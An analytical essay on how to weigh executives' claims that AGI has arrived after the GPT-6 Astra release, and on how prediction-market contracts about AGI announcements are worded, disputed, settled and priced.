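Amodei also told Patel that the technology had developed about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two. An error of that size is nearly as large as the forecast itself. According to the summary, Anthropic limits its purchases of computing power because buying it one year too early could bankrupt a company that was right about everything else. Sceptics could take this caution as a sign of private doubt, but a sincere believer who thought the date could slip by a year would be just as cautious. The caution therefore supports a wide range of dates but is weak evidence for where the centre of that range is.

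### The declarations of September 2026

A claim that AGI has already arrived gives no future date to convert into a probability. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 prompted several such claims within a week, some stronger than others.

On a podcast two days before the release, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and said that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

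The first half is a complaint about the term AGI and shouldn't be read as doubt about the technology. Altman had made the same complaint a year earlier, when *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he no longer found the term useful. In July 2026 he said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August, Latent Space (2026), in *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026*, understood him to have told *TIME* that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. His dismissal of the term is good evidence that he doesn't treat it as a measurement, which is relevant when interpreting his OpenAI colleagues' use of it.

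At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He said that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) put in the headline for Axios.

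Brockman's "I do think we're there" implies that he puts the probability above 50% that AGI exists by some standard he has in mind. "Might" is weaker, and it concerns whether Astra in particular will get the credit. "Welcome to the AGI era" gives no probability. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in the one big moment he had once predicted. Such a belief is hard to test because no single observation would show that the era has not begun.

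Even the definition of AGI is uncertain. Constantin says OpenAI defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". The company has used that phrase elsewhere, but it differs from the economic test in its charter. Someone could conclude from the same evidence that Astra meets one definition but not the other.

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman did not say yes or no. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to the old agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack, a technology site. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and posted benchmark results, so the record supports "OpenAI's president believes AGI has arrived" but not "OpenAI has declared AGI". Whether that difference changes how a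 prediction market contract resolves depends on the contract's resolution criteria.

The most direct claim came from outside the company. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang didn't define AGI. He gave the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model and the number coming next, which relate to the model's cost and don't measure what it can do.

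Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved, Fortune (2026) reported. He was applying the test of a billion-dollar company, and added that nobody had said the company must keep its value forever. In late August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Since he claimed in March that AGI had arrived, when systems were weaker, his saying it again in September is hardly evidence about Astra.

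Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The same article quotes a crypto executive calling Huang the "most credible referee".

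Huang's incentive is a reason to give his word little weight, but his claim could still be true. Marcus' complaint about the missing definition is the stronger objection, because nobody can check the claim without one. Marcus has a stake in the definition too, because of a bet in which he names ten requirements. The advisory firm Forrester criticises him for making these stricter than a definition he helped write, and thinks some of them look more like superintelligence.

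Other critics had less at stake. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. That implies near certainty, and anyone with access to the model can test it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim, which also rules out a confident denial. The economist Basil Halperin told Fortune that AI had "absolutely" not matched a well-educated adult. He described spending three hours supervising an AI while it moved his playlists between music services, but he was using the older GPT-5.6, so the trial is not evidence about Astra.

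### What an insider's word is worth

A company's executives are probably the best source on what it will release within the next few months, because people inside the laboratories see models months before anyone else. In spring 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI and to much better models that year. Outsiders could not check this at the time, but the prediction of much better models came true in September.

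Insiders' advantage shrinks quickly the further ahead they forecast. Hassabis can't see the models of 2030, so he extrapolates from trends, many of which outsiders can also see. Private knowledge also doesn't explain why insiders disagree so much. Hassabis said he expected AGI around 2030, and a few months later Brockman said it was here, though each runs one of the best-informed laboratories in the world. The most likely explanation is that they mean different things by "AGI".

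The first reason to discount insiders' statements about AGI is that they have money at stake. Walsh suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and Gizmodo noted that the company was preparing to list its shares, reportedly at a value above $1 trillion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also interprets "Welcome to the AGI era" as financially motivated. Nvidia has a financial interest too, since it sells the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. A laboratory that seems close to AGI may also find it easier to hire researchers who want to be there when it happens. Amodei's incentive is partly political, since he wrote his January essay to urge lawmakers to act, and near dates make action seem urgent.

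Companies can also have a reason not to declare AGI, since doing so invites closer scrutiny from regulators. Brockman hedged, while Huang, whose company had not built the product, did not. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. A call to slow down his own company's work has an obvious commercial cost, which makes it more credible as a report of what he believes. But his essay was about safety and monitoring, and it doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

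A reader can estimate how much more likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds before the statement by this ratio gives the odds after it. This is better than applying a fixed discount to every executive's statement, which would treat all these cases alike.

A reader who, before the briefing, gave a 10% chance that Astra could match a well-educated adult across the board starts with odds of 1 to 9. Suppose Brockman would say "we're there" with 90% probability if it could and 60% if it could not, given the coming share listing and a loose definition. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, 1.5, raises the reader's probability to about 14%. For Huang, who had already made the claim about weaker systems, the two probabilities might be 95% and 90%, so his post alone would move the same reader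 from 10% to 10.5%. These inputs are invented and a reader can replace them, but a statement the speaker would have made anyway can never move the result by much.

Journalists also introduce a selection effect, because they decide whom to quote and which words to keep. On the day of the briefing, Siegler predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", which suits a headline better than Brockman's invitation to readers to decide for themselves. AGI dates collected from the news therefore come from the boldest statements of the people most willing to make them, and an average of these dates will be too early even if every speaker is honest.

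### Ten executives are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten executives say that AGI has arrived, and each statement has the ratio of 1.5 from the Brockman example. If the executives reached this view independently, a reader could multiply the ratios to get about 58, which would raise the probability from 10% to 87%. If all ten are repeating one source's judgement, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%.

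The same problem affects an average of dates. If the errors of n forecasters have a typical correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.6, ten executives' forecasts are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to less than 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI executives, but it is probably high, because they watch the same benchmarks, read the same research, compete for the same investors, and all chose careers that make most sense if AGI is near.

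The September declarations are an unusually clear case of statements that are not independent. Brockman's company, OpenAI, made Astra, Lochmiller's built the campus, and Huang's supplied the chips and owned part of OpenAI. Lochmiller was celebrating Brockman's release, and Huang was replying to Lochmiller. Only Brockman had first-hand knowledge of how the model was built and tested, so the other two declarations add almost nothing to his.

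A reader can group the speakers by where they get their information and who pays them, then count each group as roughly one source. A second source on Astra would be someone outside that supply chain who tested the model against a definition written down beforehand. The closest to this in September was the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the benchmarks OpenAI cited. It called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

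## Checking how a market on AGI will be settled

Brockman's remarks left it unclear whether OpenAI had declared AGI, which matters to anyone holding a contract on that declaration. A YES share pays a dollar only if the judges settle the contract as YES, regardless of what OpenAI has built. The price is therefore a forecast of the settlement, and a reader needs to know the rules to interpret it. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an investor's newsletter, argues that when traders distrust the settlement process, prices become an unclear mix of the event's probability and guesses about how the judges will rule.

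The price of a market on AGI can depend heavily on how traders expect the judges to treat a borderline announcement. In early June 2026, YES stood at 12 cents in Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. Traders might have seen a 12% chance of a clear announcement and no chance of a borderline one. Or they might have seen a 4% chance of a clear announcement and a 20% chance of a borderline one, and expected the judges to accept a borderline one 40% of the time. That also gives 12% (0.04 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.12), but two thirds of the price then comes from the chance that the judges accept a borderline announcement.

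### What Polymarket's contract requires

According to the rules reproduced on Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, the contract settles as YES if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026, Eastern time, that it "has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)". The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

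The contract has no clause about what the system can do, so it would pay YES even if OpenAI called a modest chatbot AGI. Journalists still use these prices to estimate when AGI will arrive. In late 2025 The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year, and suggested that such bets might offer clues to its timing.

The rules do not define "official representative". The president and the press office surely qualify, but a researcher posting on X or a board member might not. "Announces" could cover any public statement or only a deliberate corporate one. The wording also differs slightly between the title, in which OpenAI achieves AGI, and the rules, in which it creates *an* AGI. Achieving AGI could describe a gradual process, while creating an AGI suggests that the company must point to a particular system.

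ClearMarket, a site that grades contracts for clarity, gives a C to the Polymarket contract in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The rules name more than one kind of source without saying which prevails if they disagree, and the field where Polymarket can commit to a source is empty. The same problem arose in a market on Venezuela's presidential election, on which more than $6 million had traded. According to a16z crypto, official information made Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Something similar could happen with AGI if headlines reported that OpenAI had achieved it but OpenAI's own account did not, as happened at the Astra launch.

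The rules also don't specify how many outlets make a consensus. In 2025 traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. The BBC, Reuters and several other outlets wrote that he had worn one, but Polymarket stated that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed it, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. The contract eventually settled as NO.

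Polymarket used the same AGI wording in its 2025 contract. According to Struct, YES last traded at a tenth of a cent, so traders had little doubt about the result and the contract didn't test the wording.

### Would Brockman's remarks count?

A trader holding YES could argue that the president of OpenAI is an official representative, that he was speaking at the company's own press briefing, and that "I do think we're there" answers the question. The rules do not require a formal or written declaration, or any proof. The trader could also cite the headlines about an "AGI era" to support the clause on credible reporting.

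A trader holding NO would first point to the words "for me personally", which show that Brockman was giving his own opinion. The rules also require a statement that OpenAI has created an AGI, and Brockman did not say that.

The case for NO is stronger. The contract requires an announcement by the company, and Brockman passed up a direct invitation to make one. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) raises a different objection, that the launch materials did not show how Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. That is a good reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't affect how the contract settles, because the contract would pay out even on an unsupported announcement.

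The remarks do not seem to have ended the betting. On 7 September, four days after the briefing, Benzinga was still reporting what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. The contract runs to the end of December, so a clearer statement could settle it as YES.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI would treat the remarks differently. According to Solflare's account of the rules, it pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and the only source is OpenAI. The rules contain no mention of representatives or news reports, so a holder of YES would need some sign that the company endorsed its president's personal view.

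Kalshi's contract on any company is much stricter. The company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Solflare lists phrases that do not count, including "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI". The announcement must also come after the contract opened, and at least two of the listed business news sources must cover the company. Confirmation can come from the company, from US securities filings or from 19 named news organisations.

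A question copied from Manifold, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, had the loosest criteria of the four. A claim by OpenAI or by a top executive, such as Brockman, counted.

| Contract | Who has to speak | What they have to say | Who confirms it | Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created an AGI | OpenAI, and also a consensus of credible reporting | Arguable, probably NO |
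| Kalshi on OpenAI, by end of 2029 | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | OpenAI | NO unless OpenAI adopts them |
| Kalshi on any company, by end of 2030 | Any company, officially | Explicitly, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, securities filings or named news outlets | NO |
| Manifold, during 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive | A claim to have achieved AGI | Normally the question's author | Probably YES, had he made them in 2025 |

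Because of these differences, a contract on whether any company will announce AGI could be less likely to pay out than one on whether OpenAI will do so by the same deadline, even though OpenAI is a company. A loosely worded announcement from OpenAI could satisfy the OpenAI contract but fail the other contract's explicit-wording test. Exchanges can also disagree about a widely watched event. In February 2026, Kalshi called the rapper Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo ambiguous while Polymarket paid out, according to a headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page.

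### From proposal to token vote

Kalshi sorts out disputes itself. Polymarket passes them to UMA, an outside service that works as an oracle, meaning a system that supplies a blockchain with facts from the world outside it. UMA is an "optimistic" oracle because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. A settlement goes through up to five stages:

1. *Proposal.* Someone proposes YES or NO and posts a bond, a deposit that is at risk if the proposal fails. For the AGI contract, ClearMarket lists the proposers as "whitelisted", so not every trader can start the process.
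2. *Challenge.* Anyone who disagrees has a limited time to post a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. *Second challenge.* Traders can challenge twice before the question goes to a vote, according to The Defiant (2026).
4. *Debate.* Holders of UMA's tokens argue on Discord, a chat platform, and share links in support of their positions.
5. *Vote.* Each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens held, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

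The penalty rewards voters for predicting the majority, although it is meant to push them towards the correct answer. The majority's answer and the correct answer are the same when the facts are plain. But if a contract depends on whether "we're there" counts as an announcement, a voter may do better by working out what the largest holders think than by rereading the rules.

The Wall Street Journal investigated these votes in a May 2026 article, which also ran in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. It found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. The Journal could link at least 60% of the past year's active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. Traders had already disputed more than 1,150 contracts in 2026, more than in all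 of 2025. A separate analysis published by Bloomberg Tax found that 230 contracts went through the process to a decision in April, up from 79 six months earlier.

These figures are strong evidence that voters have the chance to rule in their own favour, but weaker evidence that they do, because the 300 include any dispute in which even one small holder with a stake voted, whether or not that vote changed the result. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and said the complaints came from traders who had lost money. One voter, who goes by "Scout", admitted that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on them. He argued that voters with nothing at stake spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while people like him have a reason to research it. That may be true, but he makes more money if the vote goes the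 way he has bet.

A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts trigger a UMA vote. That is an average across all the platform's contracts, including many with an obvious winner, and a vote is surely more likely when a contract depends on an undefined word. However, trading in the AGI contract had reached only about $78,000 by June, so a large token holder would have earned very little by manipulating its settlement.

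One dispute in the Journal's article resembles the Brockman question. Traders bet on whether a livestreamer known as Clavicular would announce that he and his partner were expecting a child. He did, but critics objected that the announcement was not "credible", as the rules required. The token holders ruled that it was. The ruling somewhat helps the YES side on AGI, since Polymarket's AGI contract doesn't require a credible announcement. But Clavicular had made the announcement his contract required, and it is doubtful that Brockman made the one the AGI contract requires.

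Reading the rules carefully offers limited protection. A Canadian trader bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire, and argued that Israel's truce with the Lebanese government was a different deal. Token holders rejected his reading with 87% of the vote. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA, and it often issues clarifications to head off disputes, so the rules a trader reads when buying may be incomplete by the time the market settles.

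### The date of the event and the date of its confirmation

In the spring of 2026, traders bet more than $80 million on whether Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Before traders noticed the filing, someone had proposed settling the contract as NO. A challenge led to a second proposal, also NO, and a second challenge sent the contract to a final review.

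Polymarket then added a note to the page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." But Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) points out that the rules referred to when the sale occurred. They had no condition about when anyone learned of it. *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026) reports that traders accused the platform of altering the rules after most of the money had changed hands.

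The traders had the better reading of the text, but Polymarket had a practical point, because an exchange cannot hold every contract open in case evidence turns up later. A rule set before trading began, allowing two weeks for evidence to emerge, would have satisfied both.

The source named in a contract can also change which date counts. A contract on the end of a US government shutdown relied on the website of the federal Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost, according to a16z crypto.

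The risk is smaller for the OpenAI contract, since an announcement is normally public as soon as someone makes it. It remains if, for example, an executive records an interview on 30 December and the broadcaster releases it in January. Altman has reportedly said that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. If it did so in a memo that leaked in the new year, someone holding YES would have to argue that staff count as an audience and that the date of the memo counts. Polymarket's note on Strategy suggests this argument would fail. The gap between the event and its disclosure could be much longer for a contract on the capability itself.

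### When the company controls the outcome

OpenAI can settle these contracts as YES at any time by publishing one sentence. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's standard terms for contracts on new AI models, the company likewise decides whether to release the model and is also the source that confirms the release. Kalshi's terms for a contract on OpenAI's first hardware device accept a broader set of sources, including Sam Altman by name and Kalshi's usual news organisations.

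The contract therefore largely measures a company's decision about what to say publicly. With the Microsoft payments no longer at stake, a trader has to weigh how much claiming AGI would help the company's publicity and share listing against the attention from regulators and ridicule from critics it would attract. Even a great advance in a new model may not change that balance.

The exchanges that settle these markets have interests of their own. In July 2026 ChatGPT began to display Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes this as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. Kalshi therefore has a business relationship with OpenAI, whose statements settle its AGI contract, and Kalshi itself rules on disputes over its markets. There is no sign that this has affected a settlement. The overlap has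 been closer at Polymarket, where traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket itself would launch its US platform by the end of 2025, and then argued over what would count as a launch, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025).

People who know a company's plans can also trade on them. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation into the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions, held by 60 wallets, around events at OpenAI. In one case, 13 newly created wallets placed more than $309,000 in bets in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Such timing suggests inside knowledge, but it doesn't identify the traders, and some of them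 may have been following rumours.

OpenAI forbids insider trading on prediction markets. Kalshi's contract on any company bars people who hold material non-public information and anyone employed by one of its sources, which include the announcing company. Such rules are harder to enforce on Polymarket, where anyone can trace every transaction but wallet owners use pseudonyms.

Insider trading makes the price a better forecast of the announcement, though whoever sold to the insider loses money. If the insider has seen only a draft press release, the trades add no information about what the AI can do.

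### Rewriting the question

A good test of a rule is whether two strangers with no money at stake would reach the same answer from its text alone. The version below keeps Polymarket's subject and deadline.

*Has OpenAI published a claim to have achieved AGI?* The contract settles as YES if OpenAI publishes a qualifying statement after the contract opens and by the end of 31 December 2026, US Eastern time. Otherwise it settles as NO.

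1. *Place.* The statement appears in writing on OpenAI's website or in a filing with the US securities regulator.
2. *Speaker.* The company makes the statement in its own name, as "OpenAI" or as "we" in an unsigned text. Interviews, signed essays and quotations from staff do not count.
3. *Words.* The statement says that OpenAI has achieved, attained, reached, created, built or developed "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". Opening with "we believe" does not disqualify it. "AGI era", "AGI-level", "early AGI" and "close to AGI" do not count.
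4. *Truth.* The judges ignore whether the claim is correct and which definition OpenAI has in mind.
5. *Time.* The time of publication decides. Evidence of it, such as an archived copy of the page, may emerge up to 14 days after the deadline.
6. *Later changes.* If OpenAI edits or withdraws the statement, the result stays the same.
7. *Judges.* Two people without a position in the contract apply these rules separately, and a third decides if they differ. Nobody may amend the rules once trading has begun.

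The fifth rule would have prevented the Strategy dispute, and the first removes the need to count newspapers. Before opening the contract, its author should test the text on a few people with some invented cases and rewrite any rule they disagree on. Under these rules, Brockman's remarks settle as NO because he spoke them aloud and for himself, and a leaked memo also settles as NO. An unsigned post that says "we believe we have reached AGI", published on 31 December and noticed on 4 January, settles as YES.

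Under this clearer wording, if Altman said on stage that "OpenAI has built AGI", the contract would still pay NO unless the claim also appeared in an unsigned text, even though almost everyone would agree that the company had declared it. Counting speeches by named executives would fix that but bring back the argument over who speaks for the company and who is giving a personal view. The rewrite also gives OpenAI's lawyers even more control, since they could keep one phrase off the website while executives used it everywhere else. To measure capability, the contract would have to replace the announcement with a test, as Metaculus does, and specify who runs it and what score passes.

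Almost any statement that satisfied the new rules would also satisfy Polymarket's, so the new contract should trade at the same price as Polymarket's or lower. If both were open at once, the difference in price would be roughly the part of Polymarket's price that comes from the chance of a borderline remark. In the example with a 4% chance of a clear announcement, Polymarket's contract would cost 12 cents and the new one no more than about 4 cents.

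## Turning a market price into a probability

Even when a contract's rules are clear, its price can differ from the probability that it will settle as YES, because traders face trading costs and give up the return they could earn elsewhere while the exchange holds their money. The difference is tiny for a football match next Saturday, but it can be large for AGI contracts, which run for months or years, often at low prices and with few traders.

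### The price a trader can get

Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. In the trades that Struct lists for the six days up to 11 June 2026, buyers of YES paid 13 cents, while traders who sold immediately received about 11.6 cents. The "12%" shown on the contract's page was between these two prices.

Fees widen the gap. One purchase of 76.92 YES shares at 13 cents is listed at $10.30 rather than $10.00, so the buyer evidently paid a fee that raised the cost to 13.4 cents a share. NO shares cost 88 cents, or about 88.4 with the fee. A newcomer therefore had reason to buy YES only if she put the chance of an announcement above 13.4%, and NO only if she put it below 11.6%.

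On Kalshi, the standard fee has long been 7% of the price multiplied by one minus the price. That comes to 1.7 cents on a 44-cent share and 0.9 cents on a 15-cent one, so the fee is a larger percentage of the price on a long shot.

### How much money stands behind it

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) showed YES at 14% in mid-May 2026, with $68,632 traded since the contract opened in October 2025. Polymarket says this volume reflects "strong engagement" and a "deep pool of market participants". By 11 June, 504 traders had brought the volume to about $78,000, according to Struct. The 2025 contract with the same wording had drawn $358,000.

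Volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so it can make a market look bigger than it is. Open interest, the value of the shares that traders still hold, would be a better guide to how much they have at stake, but Struct does not list it. Struct listed liquidity, which normally means the value of the offers waiting to trade, as $9,139.

The recent trades were even smaller. The 25 entries in Struct's list pair up into 11 trades totaling about 330 shares. Every trade involved at least one of the same two accounts, so the price that week mostly reflected where two people had left their offers.

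Seventy-eight thousand dollars is not unusual for a market on a serious question. An Asterisk article found a median of about $42,000 in recent markets on subjects its writer considered useful. It describes Kalshi's early Covid markets, which averaged $8,000, as too small to be credible. One of them priced the chance of German cases passing 35,000 at 3%, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that number. A single miss like this is weak evidence, since 3% events do happen, but the article reports several.

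A thin market also gives experts little reason to correct its price. Suppose a researcher was sure the true chance of an OpenAI announcement was 5%, and could put $4,000 into NO at 87 cents without moving the price. She would get about 4,600 shares and expect to make 8 cents on each, or about $368 before fees. That is poor pay for careful research on OpenAI's intentions, and in practice her own buying would raise the price of NO and reduce her profit.

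### The time-value band

Her money would also be tied up until January. A trader who holds a share to settlement gives up whatever she could have earned elsewhere, and when settlement is several years away, those lost earnings can deter traders from correcting even a badly wrong price.

Let c be the price of YES, p the probability that the trader gives the event, r the yearly return she could earn elsewhere, and T the number of years until settlement. If the exchange pays no interest, buying YES means giving up c now for an average of p later. Invested elsewhere, c would have grown to c(1 + r)^T, so YES is worth buying only if

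c ≤ p / (1 + r)^T.

A NO share costs 1 − c and pays an average of 1 − p, so NO is worth buying only if

1 − c ≤ (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T.

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 5% chance within four years and can earn 4% a year in safe bonds, so a dollar in bonds would grow to $1.17 by then. She buys YES only below 4.3 cents (5 divided by 1.17). She buys NO only below 81.2 cents (95 divided by 1.17), which corresponds to a YES price above 18.8 cents. If YES trades between 4.3 and 18.8 cents, she buys neither.

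At 15 cents, for example, YES costs three times what she thinks it is worth. Buying NO at 85 cents would return 95 cents on average, a gain of about 12% over four years, but the bonds would return 17% without the risk. If every trader agreed with her, the price could stay at 15 cents for years, and a newspaper would report a 15% chance when every trader believed it was 5%.

The width of this band depends only on r and T, not on the trader's belief. When r is 4%, the band is 3.8 cents wide for a one-year contract and 14.5 cents wide for a four-year one. For a belief of 50%, the four-year band runs from 42.7 to 57.3 cents, centered on the belief. For a belief of 5%, nearly all of the band lies above the belief, so a long shot can be overpriced by much more than it can be underpriced.

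The formula slightly overstates the problem for YES holders, who would get paid early if an announcement came before the deadline. NO holders always have to wait until the deadline for their payout. Either side can sell sooner, but only at the price another trader offers.

Interest from the exchange shrinks the band. In 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as idle cash, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket has paid a similar reward on selected long-running contracts, though its page for the OpenAI contract mentions none. If an exchange pays a yearly rate i on the purchase price, the divisor (1 + r)^T becomes 1 + (1 + r)^T − (1 + i)^T. When i equals r, the divisor is 1 and the band disappears. With 3% from the exchange and 4% elsewhere, the trader in the example would buy YES below 4.8 cents and buy NO when YES was above 9.0 cents.

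Given a price, the same inequalities give the range of beliefs at which a trader would have no reason to buy or sell. The table shows these ranges for Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement, using Solflare's April prices, and for Polymarket's contract in June. Fees are left out, and the return available elsewhere is taken to be 4%.

| Contract | Price of YES | Years left | Beliefs that leave the price alone, no interest | The same, with 3% interest |
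|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, before 2027 | 13¢ | 0.56 | 11.1–13.3% | – |
| Kalshi, before 2027 | 15¢ | 0.75 | 12.5–15.4% | 14.4–15.1% |
| Kalshi, before 2028 | 26¢ | 1.75 | 20.7–27.8% | 24.7–26.5% |
| Kalshi, before 2030 | 44¢ | 3.75 | 35.1–51.0% | 41.7–45.8% |

Time value accounts for about two points of the price of Polymarket's contract, because traders who believed the probability was 11% had no reason to push the price below 13 cents. With fees included, the price is consistent with probabilities of roughly 10–14%. For Kalshi's 2030 contract, the interest rate is the most important thing to check, because without interest the price could be 44 cents even if traders generally believed the probability was 36%.

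The calculations so far treat r as the return on a safe bond. Traders also face the risk that the exchange fails or that the judges rule against a plain reading of the rules, and many would want more than 4% a year to take that risk. A trader who demands 10% a year would buy neither side at Polymarket's price of 13 cents if they put the probability anywhere from 8.3% to 13.7%.

### Whose belief the price measures

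Because traders disagree, a market's price need not equal the average of their beliefs, even without fees or delays. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006).

In Manski's model, each trader cares only about expected profit and stakes her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. Suppose budgets are equal, 13% of traders think an announcement is 60% likely, and the other 87% think it is 2% likely. The average belief is 9.5%, but the market balances at a price of 13 cents. At that price, the first group spends 13% of the money on YES at 13 cents a share, and the second spends 87% of it on NO at 87 cents a share. Both groups get the same number of shares, so every YES has a matching NO.

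The price is therefore 13 cents, although the average belief is 9.5%. In this model the price always equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is likelier than the price implies. A price of 13 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 1.7% and 24.3%. The average is near the bottom of that range if the believers are all just above 13% and the sceptics are at zero, and near the top if the believers are certain and the sceptics are just below 13%.

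Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that people rarely stake everything on a small advantage. They assumed instead that traders become more cautious as they put more of their wealth at risk. In their main case, traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their wealth pleases them as much as halving it hurts. The price then exactly equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. The crowd in the example would produce a price of 9.5 cents. When they tried other degrees of caution and other spreads of belief, the price usually stayed close to the average.

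Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model of how people bet is more realistic than Manski's, and its result is good enough for most contracts. It is less reliable for AGI, where opinion may well be split between a few people who consider an announcement likely and many who dismiss it. Some traders also stake an amount they can afford to lose, whatever the odds, which is closer to Manski's model. Both models describe what traders believe, which may be wrong.

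### Long shots and distant deadlines

Bookmakers and economists have long known that bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite–long-shot bias. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), Lionel Page and Robert Clemen looked for this bias in a large set of prediction market trades. Prices close to the deadline were reasonably well calibrated, but prices for events further off clearly showed the bias.

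Page and Clemen attribute the pattern to the time value of money, using the same reasoning as for the band above. They also found that only traders willing to accept a low return could have profited from the mispricing. The error can therefore persist in AGI contracts even when experienced traders know about it.

The correction goes in opposite directions for low and high prices. OpenAI's contract at 13 cents is a long shot, so the probability is more likely below the price than above it. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 stood at 73 cents in June 2026, four and a half years before its deadline. If Kalshi paid no interest, traders who put the probability anywhere from 68% to 87% would have no reason to trade at that price, and the middle of that range is above the price. Kalshi does pay interest, which makes the correction smaller, but it would still be a mistake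 to adjust every AGI price downwards out of general scepticism.

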